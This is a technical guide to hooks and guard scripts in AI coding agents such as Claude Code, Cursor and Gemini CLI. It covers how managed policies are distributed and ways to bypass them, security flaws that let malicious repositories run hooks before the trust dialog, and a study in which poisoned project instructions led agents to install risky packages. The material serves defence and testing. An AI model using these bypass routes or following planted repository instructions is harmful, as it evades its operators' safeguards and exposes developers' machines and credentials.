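By default, Claude Code uses the first source in the table that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose the security team installs a hook through `managed-settings.json`, and someone later sets the company's default model in the admin console. Claude Code then takes its policy from the server and drops the whole file, including the hook, without a warning. Running `/status` on a developer's machine shows which source is in use and, since version 2.1.242, which ones Claude Code skipped.

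The same version added a way to combine sources. If the highest-ranking source sets `"managedSourcesBehavior": "merge"`, Claude Code runs the hooks from all three. For locks such as `allowManagedHooksOnly`, it applies the strictest value.

Server delivery needs no access to individual machines, but it has several gaps:

- A new or changed hook waits for the developer to accept it in an interactive session. In a session that an editor extension or the Agent SDK hosts, the change applies for the current run.
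- Claude Code fetches the console's settings only if it connects directly to Anthropic's API with an eligible account. Developers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, don't receive them.
- Sessions of Anthropic's Cowork agent never fetch settings from the console. On the user's own machine, they normally read the device's policy instead.

Claude Code's cloud sessions have the opposite limit. They run on Anthropic's machines and can't read a policy file or profile from the developer's laptop, so their hooks must come from the server. A company that uses both cloud and Cowork sessions may need to deliver hooks in two ways.

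Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the console can send different policies to different groups. *Deploy managed settings* says it can't yet, but *Managed settings* says it can on an Enterprise plan. This matters if, for example, only the payments team needs a certain guard.

A typing error can also remove a policy, because Claude Code ignores the entire `managed-settings.json` file, including its hooks, if it isn't valid JSON. Claude Code treats an invalid value for `allowManagedHooksOnly` as `true`, which is safer. `claude doctor` lists the rejected entries.

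A developer with administrator rights can bypass managed settings by editing the file or profile, though device-management software can restore it on a schedule. The settings apply only to Claude Code, so a company that allows several agents needs a policy for each.

### Distribution in Cursor

Cursor's names for its two organisation levels are easy to confuse. "Enterprise" hooks come from a system-wide file on the machine, while "team" hooks come from the web dashboard and are available only on the Enterprise plan.

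The company has to install and update the system-wide file itself, usually with device-management software. Cursor delivers dashboard hooks when team members log in and synchronises them every thirty minutes. An administrator can target a hook to an operating system, which helps when a guard needs different scripts for Windows and macOS.

Device-management software can also write to each user's `~/.cursor/hooks.json`. This is convenient for installing a formatter but a weak way to enforce a guard, because users can normally edit files in their home directory.

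Cursor's cloud agents don't run user-level hooks, so a guard that must cover them has to go in the repository or, on the Enterprise plan, in the dashboard. Workers hosted on a company's own machines run the same project and organisation hooks. Anyone with commit access can remove a repository guard, and even a dashboard hook doesn't cover a cloud agent's early read-only turns.

Cursor documents no equivalent of `allowManagedHooksOnly` on its hooks page. An organisation can add hooks that take priority over a project's, but the project's hooks still run.

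### A company-wide ban in each product

Suppose a company wants no agent to edit anything in a `config/production` directory. One script, `/opt/company/guard.py`, can serve all three products:

```python
import json, os, sys

try:
    call = json.load(sys.stdin)
    path = os.path.expanduser(call["tool_input"]["file_path"])
    full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(call["cwd"], path))
    full = full.replace("\\", "/").lower()
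except Exception as error:
    print(f"The guard failed: {error}", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

if "/config/production/" in full:
    print("Ask the release team to make this change", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The call to `lower()` matters because macOS and Windows normally treat `Config` and `config` as the same directory.

For Claude Code, the administrator puts this in `managed-settings.json`:

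```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3",
            "args": ["/opt/company/guard.py"],
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

For Cursor, this goes in `/etc/cursor/hooks.json`:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "hooks": {
    "preToolUse": [
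      {
        "command": "python3 /opt/company/guard.py",
        "matcher": "Write|Delete",
        "failClosed": true
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Cursor has a separate tool type for deleting files, so the matcher has to include it. Cursor's sample input for `preToolUse` shows a shell command, not a file edit, so the administrator should log one real edit to find the path field's name. If it isn't `file_path`, the script fails and blocks every edit, which people will notice quickly.

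For Gemini CLI, the file is `/etc/gemini-cli/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "BeforeTool": [
      {
        "matcher": "write_file|replace",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "name": "production-guard",
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3 /opt/company/guard.py",
            "timeout": 5000
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Gemini CLI's ban is the weakest of the three. The order of its levels is uncertain. It also has the commands `/hooks disable <name>` and `/hooks disable-all`, and Google's hooks page mentions no exception for hooks from the system file. The administrator should try `/hooks disable production-guard` from an ordinary account before relying on the guard.

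In all three products, the company must protect the script as well as the configuration. If developers can edit `/opt/company/guard.py`, they can empty it without changing any managed setting. Only administrators should have write access to the file and its directory.

If the company moves the Claude Code policy to the admin console, the console will deliver the settings but not the script they name. On a machine without the script, Python exits with code 2, so Claude Code blocks every edit. Cloud sessions would have the same problem. The company could use an HTTP hook instead, provided that the cloud machine can reach the company's server.

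For a fixed directory like this one, a managed `Edit` deny rule in Claude Code is simpler than a script, and a hook that returns `allow` can't override it. Programs started by shell commands can still bypass both the rule and the script.

### Project hooks as untrusted code

Command hooks run with the developer's permissions. They can read private keys, delete files or send data over the network, and the agent doesn't ask for approval before each run. This is also true of project hooks, which someone else may have written.

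The hook can also run before any tool call. Claude Code runs `SessionStart` hooks when the session opens. Cursor runs `workspaceOpen` hooks when the developer opens the folder, before any agent starts work.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research describe three ways such a hook could reach a developer. An attacker could hide it in a pull request among ordinary code changes, publish a useful-looking repository that contains it, or add it to a company's code through a colleague's compromised account. The researchers argue that developers think of configuration files as harmless metadata and review them less carefully than code.

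Reviewers should therefore treat changes in `.claude/`, `.cursor/` and `.gemini/` as changes to executable code. They need to read the scripts as well as the settings, because a harmless-looking entry such as `python3 tools/format.py` runs whatever that file contains.

### Workspace trust

The main defence is workspace trust, which asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before its code can run.

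In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from any settings file, including the user's own `~/.claude/settings.json`, until the user accepts the trust dialog. Trust in a parent directory can extend to the folders inside it, so accepting the dialog in `~/code` may also cover a repository cloned there later. If the user starts Claude Code directly in the home directory, the trust lasts only for that session.

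Non-interactive runs have much weaker protection. When run with the `-p` flag or through the Agent SDK, Claude Code shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted. Suppose a build server uses `claude -p` to review pull requests from the public. If the server checks out a contributor's branch, a hook in that branch's `.claude/settings.json` can run on the server before anyone has read the code. The hook inherits nearly all the environment variables, which may include access tokens.

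Anthropic suggests reviewing the repository's settings first, using the `--bare` option, or turning hooks off for the run with `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'`. The last option works well with managed settings on the build server because it stops the repository's hooks while the company's managed guard keeps running.

Hooks in a project's subagent files follow a stricter rule. They run only after someone has accepted the trust dialog for the folder, and a `-p` run doesn't count as acceptance. This blocks some untrusted code, but a guard defined in a subagent file may not run on a build server where nobody has accepted the dialog. Hooks in project skills don't have this restriction and run under `-p` once the user or the model invokes the skill.

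Cursor runs project hooks only in a trusted workspace. A company that depends on this restriction should check that workspace trust is switched on for its developers.

Gemini CLI calls its version Folder Trust. In an untrusted folder, it doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. If Folder Trust is on, a non-interactive run in an untrusted folder stops with an error. The operator of a build server then has to bypass the check deliberately, whereas in Claude Code the operator has to remember to add protection.

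Gemini CLI also fingerprints each project hook. If a hook's name or command changes, for example after a `git pull`, Gemini CLI treats it as a new, untrusted hook and warns the user before running it. Anthropic's hooks reference describes no similar check for Claude Code, which normally picks up edits to hook settings automatically during a session.

### Security flaws in Claude Code's trust check

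Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the first flaw on July 21, 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released hooks. They built a project with a `SessionStart` hook that opened the Calculator app. When they started Claude Code and accepted its trust dialog, Calculator opened immediately. An attacker could have used the same method to run a harmful program.

The dialog's original wording was that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that users would be asked again before anything ran. Anthropic completed its fix on August 26, making the warning clearer about what accepting the dialog meant but not adding a separate approval for each hook. Fluid Attacks' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected.

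This flaw's GitHub advisory number is GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6. CVE-2025-59536, which appears in the title of the Check Point article, is the second flaw the researchers found. It let a project approve its own MCP servers, which Claude Code started before the user had answered the trust dialog. GitLab's *Claude Code can execute commands prior to the startup trust dialog* (2025) describes the general problem as a bug in the dialog. Anthropic fixed it in September 2025, so MCP servers had to wait for the user's approval.

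The third finding, CVE-2026-21852, involved a project setting that redirected Claude Code's requests to another server. Claude Code sent the user's API key there before the user had accepted the dialog. Since a fix in December 2025, Claude Code has waited for acceptance before making any API requests. Donenfeld and Vanunu published all three findings in February 2026, after the fixes.

Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports that hooks and a setting for fetching API keys, both in a project's configuration, could run code before the trust dialog appeared.

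Another flaw, CVE-2026-40068, became public in April 2026. Claude Code used a file from Git to decide whether a folder belonged to a project the user already trusted, without checking the file's contents. According to OSV's *Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a malicious repository could point the file at a trusted folder, and Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and run the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know the path of a folder the victim had trusted.

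A month earlier, OSV (2026) had published CVE-2026-33068, a vulnerability that didn't depend on hooks. It let a repository put the user into a permissive mode without the trust dialog.

Clearer wording could address the first flaw, which concerned what users understood when they accepted the dialog, but not the later ones, which bypassed the dialog. To prevent such bypasses, a program must not act on anything in the repository until the user has answered, which is difficult when it needs some of those files to identify the project.

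### Trusting a folder or trusting a hook

Accepting a whole folder is a broad decision, because a developer may have read the source code without noticing the hooks, and new hooks may be added later. Datadog Security Labs found that after the user trusts a project, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still prompts them to review each command hook that an administrator hasn't supplied.

Unlike a general warning, a separate review shows the user the command that will run. But each prompt delays the start of work, and if a project has a dozen hooks, the user may approve them all without reading them.

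The check is also limited because the user reviews the hook's definition, not the contents of the file it runs. Gemini CLI's fingerprints appear to have the same limit, since Google says they track the hook's name and command. If the command is `.gemini/hooks/security.sh`, a later commit can replace the whole script without changing the name or command, and by Google's description, Gemini CLI would show no warning.

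Project settings other than hooks can also start programs. In Datadog's tests, Codex started a project's local MCP server after the user trusted the folder, without the extra review that hooks receive. In Claude Code, a project's environment settings could redirect an automatic search for Git to a program inside the repository. Restricting hooks alone wouldn't have prevented either. For a repository from an unknown source, a disposable container without credentials is safer because it limits the damage whichever setting starts the program.

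## Moving a hook from one coding agent to another

A team that uses several coding agents can share one script for a simple guard. Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI all send the script JSON on standard input, put the tool's arguments in a field called `tool_input`, and block the call if the script exits with 2. Most of the other details differ:

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
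| Event | `PreToolUse` | `preToolUse` | `BeforeTool` |
| Shell tool | `Bash` | `Shell` | `run_shell_command` |
| Tools that write files | `Edit`, `Write` | `Write` | `write_file`, `replace` |
| Field for the decision | `permissionDecision` | `permission` | `decision` |
| Field for a rewrite | `updatedInput` | `updated_input` | `tool_input` |
| Sending a call to the user | `ask` | Not enforced on `preToolUse` | Not documented |
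| Unit of `timeout` | Seconds | Seconds | Milliseconds |

Renaming fields and converting units takes care of most rows. It can't add an `ask` to a product that doesn't enforce one.

### One guard for three products

Files named `.env` often hold passwords and access keys. This script refuses edits to them in all three products:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, os, sys

def refuse(reason):
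    print(reason, file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

try:
    call = json.load(sys.stdin)
    args = call["tool_input"]
    path = args.get("file_path") or args["path"]
    base = call.get("cwd") or call["workspace_roots"][0]
    full = os.path.join(base, os.path.expanduser(path))
    names = [os.path.basename(p).lower()
             for p in (full, os.path.realpath(full))]
except Exception as error:
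    refuse(f"The .env guard failed: {error!r}")

if any(n == ".env" or n.startswith(".env.") for n in names):
    refuse("Don't edit .env files. Ask the user to make this change.")
```

The script doesn't check the tool's name, because the matcher in each product's settings already selects the file tools. Claude Code and Gemini CLI put the path in `file_path`. Cursor doesn't document the arguments of its `Write` tool, so the script also tries `path` as a guess, and blocks the call if it finds neither. The script checks the file's name before and after following symbolic links. It also blocks `.env.example`, a template that many projects want the agent to edit, so some teams will need to add an exception.

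If the script is in the repository as `tools/env_guard.py`, Claude Code needs this entry in `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3 \"${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/tools/env_guard.py\"",
            "timeout": 10,
            "onFailure": "block"
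          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Cursor needs this in `.cursor/hooks.json`:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "hooks": {
    "preToolUse": [
      {
        "command": "python3 tools/env_guard.py",
        "matcher": "Write|Delete",
        "timeout": 10,
        "failClosed": true
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Gemini CLI needs this in `.gemini/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "BeforeTool": [
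      {
        "matcher": "write_file|replace",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "name": "env-guard",
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3 \"$GEMINI_PROJECT_DIR/tools/env_guard.py\"",
            "timeout": 10000
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Because the agents share the script, it can only block a call or return no decision. It can't approve a call, rewrite it, ask the user to confirm it, add a note for the model or stop the agent. For example, a team could use `ask` in Claude Code to make the user confirm each edit to `.env`, but this script can't do that. The script also can't rely on information that only one product supplies, such as Claude Code's permission mode.

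The reason for a denial may also get lost in Cursor, which doesn't document where text from standard error goes. The script can recognise Cursor by the `cursor_version` field and print a JSON denial with an `agent_message` before it exits with code 2. One of Cursor's examples combines JSON with exit code 2.

### Claude Code hooks inside Cursor

Cursor can also run hooks from Claude Code's settings files. As of November 2026, Cursor loads them from the project's `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` and from the user's `~/.claude/settings.json`, according to its *Third Party Hooks* page. This import is on by default, and Cursor runs the hooks from every source, so with the entries above, the `.env` guard would run twice for each edit.

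Running a guard twice does no harm, but a hook with side effects repeats them. In the forum thread *Duplicate notifications when using Claude hooks alongside Cursor*, a user reported that Claude Code `Stop` hooks fired in Cursor with no Claude Code session running. The user traced the duplicates to extra model sessions that Cursor starts in the background. A team can turn off the import in Cursor's settings or keep each hook in only one file. For a guard, it is better to keep the native Cursor entry, because Cursor doesn't list `onFailure` among the supported features for imported hooks.

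Cursor translates a Claude Code hook's event name, tool names and response. A hook with the matcher `Bash` runs for Cursor's `Shell` tool, and `Edit` and `Write` both become `Write`. Cursor also sets `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` for every hook, so commands that use it to find a script still work.

The translation changes some hooks in ways that are easy to miss:

- Cursor maps the `permissionDecisionReason` of a denial to `user_message`, the field for the user. The model may therefore not learn why the call failed or what to do instead.
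- Cursor's table of tool names has no entry for MCP tools. Claude Code calls a tool `mcp__memory__create_entities` where Cursor's matcher expects `MCP:create_entities`, so a guard for an MCP server may never run.
- Cursor doesn't support `PermissionRequest` hooks, so automatic approvals from such hooks don't carry over.
- Claude Code's managed settings aren't among the files that Cursor loads. A company has to install its policy hooks in Cursor separately.

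Cursor's list of supported features also leaves out `args`, the Claude Code field that passes arguments to a program without a shell. If Cursor ignores it, a hook with `"command": "python3"` and the script's path in `args` would start Python with no script. Python would then try to run the JSON on standard input as code and either crash or do nothing, so the edit would go ahead. The Claude Code entry above avoids this by putting the whole command in one string.

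Cursor's sample Claude Code settings file mistakenly uses the matcher `Shell`, which isn't the name of a Claude Code tool. A hook copied from the sample therefore runs in Cursor but never in Claude Code. The matcher `Bash` works in both.

Users have found further gaps in Cursor's support for Claude Code hooks. A reply in *Gaps in claude-code SessionStart support* confirmed that Cursor rejects plain text from a `sessionStart` hook and recognises only `additional_context`, not `additionalContext`. In *Claude hooks don't work*, a user reported that Cursor never loaded hooks from `.claude/settings.json`, although the same hook ran immediately from `.cursor/hooks.json`. These reports concern individual versions, but they are a good reason to trigger an imported guard once before relying on it.

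### GitHub Copilot CLI

According to GitHub as of August 2026, its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, also reads `.claude/settings.json` from the repository. The script's input format depends on how the event name is capitalized. Under `PreToolUse`, Copilot uses Claude Code's field names, such as `tool_input`, and translates its own tool names, so `create` becomes `Write`. Under `preToolUse`, the script receives `toolName` and `toolArgs`, and the `.env` guard would block every call it ran on because it couldn't find `tool_input`.

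Copilot differs from Claude Code in some details even when a hook uses the Claude Code spelling. Copilot requires a regular expression to match the tool's whole name, so `.*Edit` is safer than `Edit.*` for names that end in "Edit". On Windows, Copilot reports its PowerShell tool as `Bash`, so a script that expects Bash commands may receive PowerShell ones. Copilot's documented field for rewriting a tool's input is `modifiedArgs`, not `updatedInput`.

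A hook that exits with code 1 to show a warning in Claude Code will block the call in Copilot. This is a recent change, as GitHub still said in May 2026 that hook failures never block the agent.

The largest difference in meaning is in `permissionRequest`. In Claude Code, a deny rule still blocks a call that a `PermissionRequest` hook approves. Copilot runs `permissionRequest` hooks before its permission rules, and if a hook returns `allow` or `deny`, Copilot skips the rest of the permission check. If several hooks return decisions, later ones override earlier ones. A broad approval hook that only saves clicks in Claude Code could therefore override a prohibition in Copilot once someone adapts its output to Copilot's format.

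GitHub's cloud agent reads hooks only from `.github/hooks/*.json` in the repository, so it ignores the Claude Code file. It treats a hook's `ask` as `deny`, because no user is there to answer.

### Other coding agents

The vendors of several other agents have adopted parts of the same design. The dates in this table are those of the documentation:

| Agent | Event | Effect of exit code 2 | Difference that affects a copied hook |
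|---|---|---|---|
| Auggie (November 2026) | `PreToolUse` | Blocks the call | `deny` is the only decision that works |
| Crush (May 2026) | `PreToolUse` | Blocks the call | Calls made by subagents don't trigger hooks |
| Mistral Vibe (December 2026) | `pre_tool` | Counts as a failed hook | The call continues unless `strict` is on |
| Docker's cagent (March 2026) | `pre_tool_use` | Blocks the call | The shell command is in `cmd`, not `command` |

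Augment Code's agent, Auggie, accepts Cursor's event names and treats `beforeShellExecution`, `beforeReadFile` and `beforeMCPExecution` as `PreToolUse`. Its documentation describes translating the names but not the input. A Cursor script for `beforeShellExecution` looks for `command` at the top level of the input and won't find it if Auggie sends its usual tool input. Auggie doesn't yet act on `allow` or `ask`, so a hook that asks for confirmation would have no effect.

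Charm describes Crush as broadly compatible with Claude Code hooks, but Crush's tool names are in lower case and its matchers are regular expressions, so the matcher `Bash` may not select its `bash` tool. Crush also sends the event's name in `event`, where Claude Code uses `hook_event_name`. Exit code 49 ends the whole turn in Crush, while Claude Code treats it as an ordinary failure. Charm chose that number because ordinary errors and signals don't use it.

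Crush's incomplete hook coverage matters more than the names. A Crush hook can stop the main agent from starting a subagent, but it can't check what the subagent does afterwards. The `.env` guard also covers edits by subagents in Claude Code, but in Crush the main agent could accidentally bypass it by delegating the edit.

Mistral Vibe breaks the one rule that the other agents in the table share. Mistral treats every non-zero exit code as a failed hook, so the `.env` guard blocks edits there only with `strict = true`:

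```toml
[[hooks]]
name = "env-guard"
type = "pre_tool"
match = "re:edit|write_file"
command = "python3 tools/env_guard.py"
strict = true
```

The script can instead exit with 0 and print a JSON object with `decision` set to `deny` and a `reason`. Gemini CLI and Crush accept the same object. Vibe doesn't run hooks from plugins written for Claude Code and reports them as unsupported.

Docker's agent, cagent, uses a hook format close to Claude Code's, but with underscores in names such as `permission_decision`. On Docker's *Hooks* page, the shell tool's input contains `cmd`, so a script that looks up `command` and treats a missing value as empty text would let every command through.

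*The Agent Hook Convergence* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI had ten hook events by June 2026. Codex reads hooks from `hooks.json`, runs them in parallel and lets a call proceed when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, according to *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026). Its event names match Claude Code's, but it edits files through the `apply_patch` tool, according to the translation library agent-hooks-bridge. One patch can change several files, so a guard for Codex has to find the paths in the patch's text. The `.env` guard expects a single path and would need a separate branch to handle patches.

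### Adapters

An adapter library translates between the agents' formats, so a developer can write the check once. One such library, agent-hooks-bridge, supports Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The developer's function returns a `decision` and a `reason`, which the library converts to `permission` and `agent_message` for Cursor. The model therefore receives the explanation, whereas Cursor's own hook import sends it to the user.

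When a Cursor event has no matching field, agent-hooks-bridge drops the value and writes a warning. For example, it drops a rewrite on `beforeShellExecution`, because Cursor accepts rewrites only on `preToolUse`. The original command can then run, which is dangerous if the rewrite was meant to remove a secret.

`ask` is the hardest decision to translate. agent-hooks-bridge's *Cursor Adapter* records three different results, depending on the version of Cursor:

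| Cursor version | What happens after `ask` |
|---|---|
| Before 2.4.21 | Cursor prompts the user |
| 2.4.21 to the end of 2.x | Cursor denies the call |
| 3.x, last checked on 3.2.16 | Cursor runs the call without a prompt |

The page doesn't specify which event these tests used. Cursor still listed `ask` as a valid decision for `beforeShellExecution` in September, so the result may not apply to that event. The adapter reads `cursor_version` from the input and changes `ask` to `deny` on every version from 2.4.21 onward. This blocks calls that a person might have approved, but it lets none of them run without review.

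The Python library agentseam follows a similar policy across 17 agents. If an agent can't ask the user, agentseam blocks the call. If the agent can't rewrite the arguments, agentseam asks the user about the original call, or blocks it if the agent can't ask. It also blocks the call if the developer's function raises an error. If the agent stops the whole script or never starts it, the agent's own failure setting determines whether the call runs.

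agentseam also publishes a table of what 27 agents can enforce, including some that it doesn't support. The evidence for each row varies. Among the 17 supported agents, only the rows for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot in VS Code rest on runs of the real product, and the last three of those runs were partial. The Gemini CLI row comes from its source code, and the other twelve come from documentation or third-party installations. The table describes Claude Code as unable to fail closed, which conflicts with Anthropic's documentation of `onFailure`. It may predate that setting.

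Security companies and toolmakers have also released adapters. Checkmarx's *ast-cx-hooks* covers seven agents, and Speakeasy's *agenthooks* (2026) covers six. Speakeasy advertises "zero data-fidelity loss", which a library can achieve for the hook's input by passing on every field, but not for the hook's answer. For example, Checkmarx's table lists the editor Windsurf as accepting only exit code 2, so no library can make a hook there ask the user or rewrite a call.

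An adapter is worth the extra dependency if a team needs rewrites or approvals in several agents. For the `.env` guard, three short configuration entries are easier to check than a library that runs before every edit. An adapter's maintainers also have to keep up with each vendor's changes. Cursor, for example, has twice changed how it handles `ask`.

### How widespread hooks are, and whether a standard exists

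*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Nine had hooks or a similar way to run a user's code at set points in the agent loop. The exceptions were Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines.

The nine agents can't necessarily all run the same script, because two of them don't depend on a separate script that reads JSON and returns an exit code. Pi's extensions are TypeScript modules that respond to about 33 kinds of event, and OpenCode's plugins are functions inside the program.

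Barbaste and colleagues also describe hooks as distinctive to Claude Code in April 2026 and dominant by July, which overstates how quickly they spread. Gemini CLI, which is in their sample, had turned hooks on by default in January, and Cursor, which isn't, had offered them since autumn 2025.

Codex copied Claude Code's hook event names exactly, and it can offer to convert a user's Claude Code settings into its own format. OpenHands, an open-source agent, reads Claude Code's plugin format. Vaughan's account of five agents arriving at the same design independently therefore doesn't fit Codex, at least in its event names.

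No formal standard for hooks appears to exist. Vaughan wrote in June 2026 that no standards body had coordinated the shared design. The obvious home for a standard would be the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced in December 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block as co-founders. *AGENTS.md as an Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the foundation's three founding projects, none of which is a hook protocol: the Model Context Protocol, Block's agent goose and the AGENTS.md format for project instructions.

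OpenHook's *Introduction* proposes a common JSON format for the data that agents send to hooks. Developers would not have to guess which agent sent an event, but only if vendors adopted the format. The existing formats are hard to track. Even the proposal's comparison of them lists Claude Code's session field as `sessionId`, while Anthropic documents it as `session_id`.

Claude Code's format is the closest thing to a standard, because other vendors support it or copy its names. But Anthropic can change it at any time, and other vendors may support only the parts they need. A common standard would also have to define what each decision does, which is harder than agreeing on field names. For example, two agents can both accept `allow`, but one may still check its deny rules afterwards while the other skips them.

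## What hooks have been used to enforce, and how well it worked

Vendors publish sample policies to teach their protocols, usually without test results. Google's secret scanner and Cursor's Kubernetes guard are two examples, and their code shows what each would miss. Researchers have measured how well hooks work for package installations.

### Scanning file writes for secrets

The credential guard that Palencia and colleagues published for Gemini CLI searches new text for this pattern:

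```text
api[_-]?key|password|secret|AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}
```

The last part matches the ID of an Amazon access key, which starts with "AKIA". The rest are ordinary words, and the search is case-sensitive. A few lines of code show the effect:

| Text the agent writes | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `password = "hunter2"` | Deny | Yes |
| `password = os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"]` | Deny | No, the password isn't in the file |
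| `import secrets` | Deny | No, this loads a standard Python module |
| `Forgot your password?` | Deny | No, this is text on a login page |
| `API_KEY = "9f2c71d0"` | Allow | No, the pattern has only lower-case letters |
| `apiKey: "9f2c71d0"` | Allow | No, because of the capital K |
| `postgres://ana:hunter2@db/shop` | Allow | No, the address contains a password |

The second row causes the most trouble because the hook denies code that reads the password from an environment variable, which is what the model should write after a denial. The denial message reports a potential secret but omits the word that matched. If the model renames the variable to `pw`, the hook allows the write with the real password in it.

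Looking for a quoted value after the suspicious word works better:

```python
pattern = r"""(password|secret|api[_-]?key)["']?\s*[:=]\s*["'][^"']{6,}["']"""
found = re.search(pattern, text, re.IGNORECASE)
```

This version gets every row right except the database address. It still misses unquoted values, which are common in `.env` files, and it flags harmless placeholders such as `password = "changeme"`. A hook can call a dedicated secret scanner, which has patterns for many more kinds of key.

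### Checking Kubernetes files

A Kubernetes manifest is a file that describes what should run on a cluster, and `kubectl apply -f web.yaml` sends one to the cluster. Teams often keep their live systems in a separate namespace, a named section of the cluster. Cursor's example guard asks for approval before the agent changes a namespace called `prod` or `production`. It runs on `beforeShellExecution` and works in four steps:

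1. It splits the command into words and checks that the first two are `kubectl apply` and that `-f` follows somewhere.
2. It opens the file named after `-f` and parses every document in it.
3. If a document or the command line names a protected namespace, it returns `ask`.
4. In all other cases, it returns `allow`.

The last step includes every case that the script can't interpret. Suppose `web.yaml` and `db.yaml` both belong to the `production` namespace:

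| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl apply -f web.yaml` | Ask | The file names `production` |
| `cd deploy && kubectl apply -f web.yaml` | Allow | The first word is `cd` |
| `kubectl --context live apply -f web.yaml` | Allow | The second word isn't `apply` |
| `kubectl apply --filename web.yaml` | Allow | The script looks only for `-f` |
| `kubectl apply -f deploy/` | Allow | The script can't read a directory as a file |
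| `kubectl delete -n production deployment web` | Allow | The script checks only `apply` |

If a manifest doesn't name a namespace, `kubectl` uses the one in the user's current settings, which might be production, and the script allows the command. Cursor's `failClosed` setting doesn't help with any of this, because the script finishes normally and prints a valid answer.

Most of these gaps would close if the script returned `ask` for every command containing `kubectl` unless it recognised the command as safe. Anyone relying on `ask` should first check that the installed version of Cursor shows a prompt. A stronger protection is to give the agent cluster credentials that can't change production, so that the cluster itself rejects any attempt.

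### Vetting package installations

Installing a package can run its author's code immediately, so a check has to come before the installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested how coding agents handle project instructions that an attacker has altered. The scenarios, run in June 2026 on nine combinations of harness and model, included misspelled package names, untrusted package servers and old versions with known vulnerabilities.

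Most agents noticed obvious misspellings but missed untrusted servers. No combination of model and harness refused to install a vulnerable package version in any of its 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the vulnerability in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the package. Results also varied by harness. One model caught an attack from an untrusted server in 10 of 10 runs in one harness and 9 of 30 in another.

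Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a `PreToolUse` hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python, that inspects each `pip install` command before it runs. `pip` is the standard installer for Python packages. The hook makes seven checks:

- whether the name is a near-miss for that of a popular package
- whether the package exists
- how old the package is
- whether the command uses an untrusted server
- whether a requirements file contains a hidden instruction to use one
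- whether the command changes `pip`'s configuration through an environment variable
- whether the requested version has a known vulnerability

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant for. In the one it missed, an error message contained an instruction to install a real but unrelated package. Every model refused on its own to install it, because nothing else in the project mentioned the package. The hook caught the vulnerable versions that the models installed, so the hook and the models' own judgment work well together.

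The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, or 0.5%. One was `tomli`, whose name is close to `toml`. Since these packages are popular, the hook could interrupt more than 0.5% of installations.

Ten out of eleven is an optimistic result, because Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on the attacks they had designed it to catch. The hook also reads only the `pip install` command line, so it misses commands such as `uv sync`, which installs a project's packages without naming them. A prompt can sometimes do the same job. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it refused one vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2. The prompt had to name the right danger, because a general warning about package sources had no effect on installs of vulnerable versions.

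### Keeping dependencies current

Agents also choose outdated packages without any attacker, because they remember version numbers from their training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, built a hook that compares each version an agent declares with the latest release in the package registry. YUL checks changes to dependency files as well as installation commands. If a version is out of date, the hook blocks the call and names the replacement:

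```text
outdated dependencies, use these versions instead:
numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4
```

It also blocks packages that don't exist, since an attacker could register a name that a model has invented.

The researchers gave two agents 60 programming tasks across six package systems. Each agent did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in total. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

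| | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version, without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| Outdated version at first, with YUL | 42 of 144 runs | 54 of 148 runs |
| Corrected after YUL's denial | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| Corrected in GitHub Actions | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Corrected in the other five systems | 10 of 13 | 25 of 25 |

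GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated build and test jobs, accounted for more than half of the outdated versions. The agents wrote its version numbers from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when v7.0.1 was the latest. They did much better with Python and npm packages, where the usual installation commands look up the latest release. YUL therefore helps most where no such command exists.

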